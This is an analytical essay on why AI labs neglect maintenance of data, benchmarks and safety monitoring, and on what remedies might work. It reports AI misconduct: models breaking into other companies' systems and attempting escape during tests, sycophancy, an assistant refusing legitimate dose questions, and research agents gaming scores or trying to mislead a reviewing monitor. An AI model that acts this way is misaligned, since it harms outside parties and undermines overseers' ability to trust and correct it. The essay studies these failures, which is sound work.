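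Of those interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes growing damage later. For example, developers trained some eye disease detection models on clean images, and the models failed in clinics on images with small specks of dust. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear, compared with five weeks in the worked example. Some began with neglected upkeep, such as when nobody serviced a camera every 12 months.

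This study is good evidence that the field undervalues careful work on data, but weaker evidence about the companies in the table. The researchers found participants partly through their professional contacts and relied on what participants told them. More than half of the participants worked at startups, often with little money, and the study didn't compare pay or promotion. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic have much larger budgets, though they probably trained in the same culture.

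Hutchinson and colleagues describe how low esteem for data work sustains itself, a pattern that SWE-bench Verified followed. A benchmark draws attention to differences between the models tested on it, so researchers explain the models carefully and take the benchmark for granted. Because they value the benchmark little, they document it poorly, which gives others even less reason to value it. Meanwhile, the benchmark becomes more useful as more people report scores on it.

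Ethics work in software firms also goes unseen because much of it consists of persuading colleagues. Wong reviews studies of employees who raise concerns about their company's products, some as their official job and others on top of it. He argues that better checklists help them little, because the obstacles are their managers' priorities and their own lack of power. When his interviewee Francine objected to helping a client, a chief officer worried that accepting her objection would "open a can of worms", since anyone might then refuse work on personal grounds. A company does need some answer to that worry. Wong's paper is a conceptual argument with one example of its own, so it can't show how common such refusals are, but it describes the position of X's safety staff quite well.

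### Four explanations

Undervaluation best explains the slow repair of tests. A culture that treats published tests as finished accounts for the 18-month delay in checking SWE-bench Verified, while money and commercial pressure don't. Undervaluation explains little else in the table. The Superalignment team had prestigious, novel work and still lost its argument over chips, and Altman's "code red" put speed and reliability ahead of new products.

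OpenAI merged its safety staff into research, so a shrinking list of safety teams doesn't necessarily mean less safety work. The merger didn't cause the failures, because OpenAI's teams missed the warnings of late May and June 27, 2026 before the July reorganization. Having separate safety teams hadn't prevented those mistakes. Judging whether the merger has helped since then would require testing records that OpenAI doesn't publish.

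The explanation that funding follows revenue fits more of the cases than any other. When paying users complained about a fault, OpenAI repaired it within days, and when people used xAI's tool to abuse strangers, the company first responded by limiting it to subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The company therefore had the means to notice the attack and was using them for customers but not in that test. The test required OpenAI to switch off anything that blocked hacking, but a detector can raise an alarm without blocking anything.

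Revenue doesn't explain all the upkeep that labs do. OpenAI spent money on auditing coding tests that customers hadn't complained about, and Anthropic's freeze on training environments delayed its own models. OpenAI acted because scores had stalled, and Anthropic because automated checks were flagging more environments than people could review. But GPT-4o's flattery raised the figures that OpenAI watched, and Anthropic had no real-time alert in the outside tests where Claude broke into other companies. So labs seem to fix the problems that customers complain about or that their existing monitoring detects. Other faults, such as mild flattery, can last for months.

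Automation could explain why an upkeep team is small without being neglected. But it can't excuse most of the failures in the table, which happened before AI could do the work or in places where nobody had applied it. Anthropic was also still advertising 24 Safeguards jobs in April 2026. Automation is a better reason to expect small teams in the future.

### What AI can take over

AI already does some upkeep. OpenAI's agents investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT, and after the summer's incidents Anthropic built a classifier that watches a model during tests. When the model tries to escape, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (Fortune, 2026). Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company paused some training environments partly to gain time to install this kind of monitoring.

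Repairing the model itself is harder, but Anthropic's fellowship programme has made progress on it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Later that year, in a larger experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of AI agents to remove ten faults from small models. The faults included sycophancy, made-up claims and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules).

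For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned on a common forum.

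The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. If a method raises a model's result from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect, it has closed half the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined these with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when the gains are uneven. A method that closes 50, 50 and 2 percent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 34 percent but a geometric mean of 17 percent.

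The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and that of a human researcher at $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

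The comparison with people makes the agents look better than they are, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

If this works on products, it weakens one of the main reasons to expect labs to neglect upkeep. When nurses complained that Wren refused questions about drug doses, the lab had to take researchers off its successor to retrain Wren. A lab with such agents might do that work overnight for the cost of some computing. In a similar test at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent. But the agent was working towards the same kind of audit that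 produced those scores, so its score may overstate how well the corrected model would behave in use.

People still have to decide what counts as a fault and build the tests for it. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from every benchmark before accepting it, and when the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Tests also have to be replaced as models outgrow them, so automated repair increases the need for evaluation refresh. In April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, so agents like these would have had no score to improve. The same was true of Anthropic's break-ins. Its checks before release didn't reveal that its models would behave so badly, and it added tests for that behaviour only afterwards.

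The repairs also had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general ability, but their check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten repaired models, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. A company couldn't use such a model in a paid product, and finding out which instructions it now ignores is also upkeep work.

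The agents also need monitoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them the agent reran the same training to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program reviewing its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor relies on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes a study in which teams of agents found more effective solutions than single agents but were less aligned.

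Some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. In 48 hours an agent can make dozens of half-hour attempts to fix flattery, but only one attempt to fix a fault that takes two days to appear. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on safety could therefore be slower than progress on capabilities, which are easier to measure. AI tools also help labs build more things that need maintenance. If AI lets a lab create three times as many training environments but check only twice as many, the backlog of unchecked environments grows.

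Software also can't settle the disputes that mattered most in several cases. A better classifier would not have led Musk to accept more restrictions. Even with a perfect flattery detector, OpenAI could still have released the model in April 2025 if its managers had given more weight to the A/B test.

### Remedies

A protected budget is the obvious remedy, but it can fail if nobody defines the units, the schedule or the person responsible, as happened with the Superalignment pledge. The money or time must also be reserved for prevention, such as the 20 hours in the worked example. Du Pont already had a larger maintenance budget than its rivals, but its mechanics spent it on breakdowns. A lab that reserved 5 percent of its staff for upkeep could use all of them to answer complaints. The reserve also has to last beyond the first success. A member of Du Pont's team predicted that as soon as problems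 fell, people would "be taken away from the effort", and company-wide cuts later removed them.

Rules tied to the work have done better than percentages. Anthropic's reassigned teams could return to their products only after meeting set security criteria, so the size of the effort depended on the state of the systems. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable agents, so spending on it rises with use. Rules can also give upkeep staff authority. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts would have helped more in June 2026 than extra staff, because the people on call had seen the alert and let the test continue. Such a rule works only while executives don't weaken or override it, and there is no public case yet of OpenAI's limit facing a launch deadline.

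Published accounts have the best record in these cases. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to find break-ins that its own systems had missed for three months. Published audits also let researchers compare faults across tests. But a company chooses what to disclose, and a good postmortem doesn't prevent the next failure. Claude Code got worse seven months after Anthropic's first postmortem. Companies would find it harder to be selective if they published figures regularly. Useful figures would include the number of flagged conversations that nobody reviewed, the age of the oldest known fault, and the number of days testers had with each final model.

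Outside auditors are good at finding technical faults quickly, but they have been much less able to examine why staff left a fault in place, because the labs decide which dates and systems auditors may look at. Auditors also can't make a company repair anything. The auditor who reported broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro got no answer. Auditors would help most if a lab had to publish its response to each finding by a fixed date, with a reason for any fault it chose to leave.

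Promotion criteria have the least evidence behind them, since no lab publishes who gets promoted. Changing them would have made no difference to Grok or to the Superalignment team. It might help with evaluation refresh, where people with the right skills have little reason to choose the work. It is hard to give credit for preventing harm, but Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty training environments offers one way. The company trained a model without the usual repairs, which gave it an estimate of the harm its reviewers had prevented. A manager could cite that estimate in a promotion case. The engineer who has kept Wren's classifier running could do the same more cheaply by testing last year's version on this month's fraud and counting the cases it misses.
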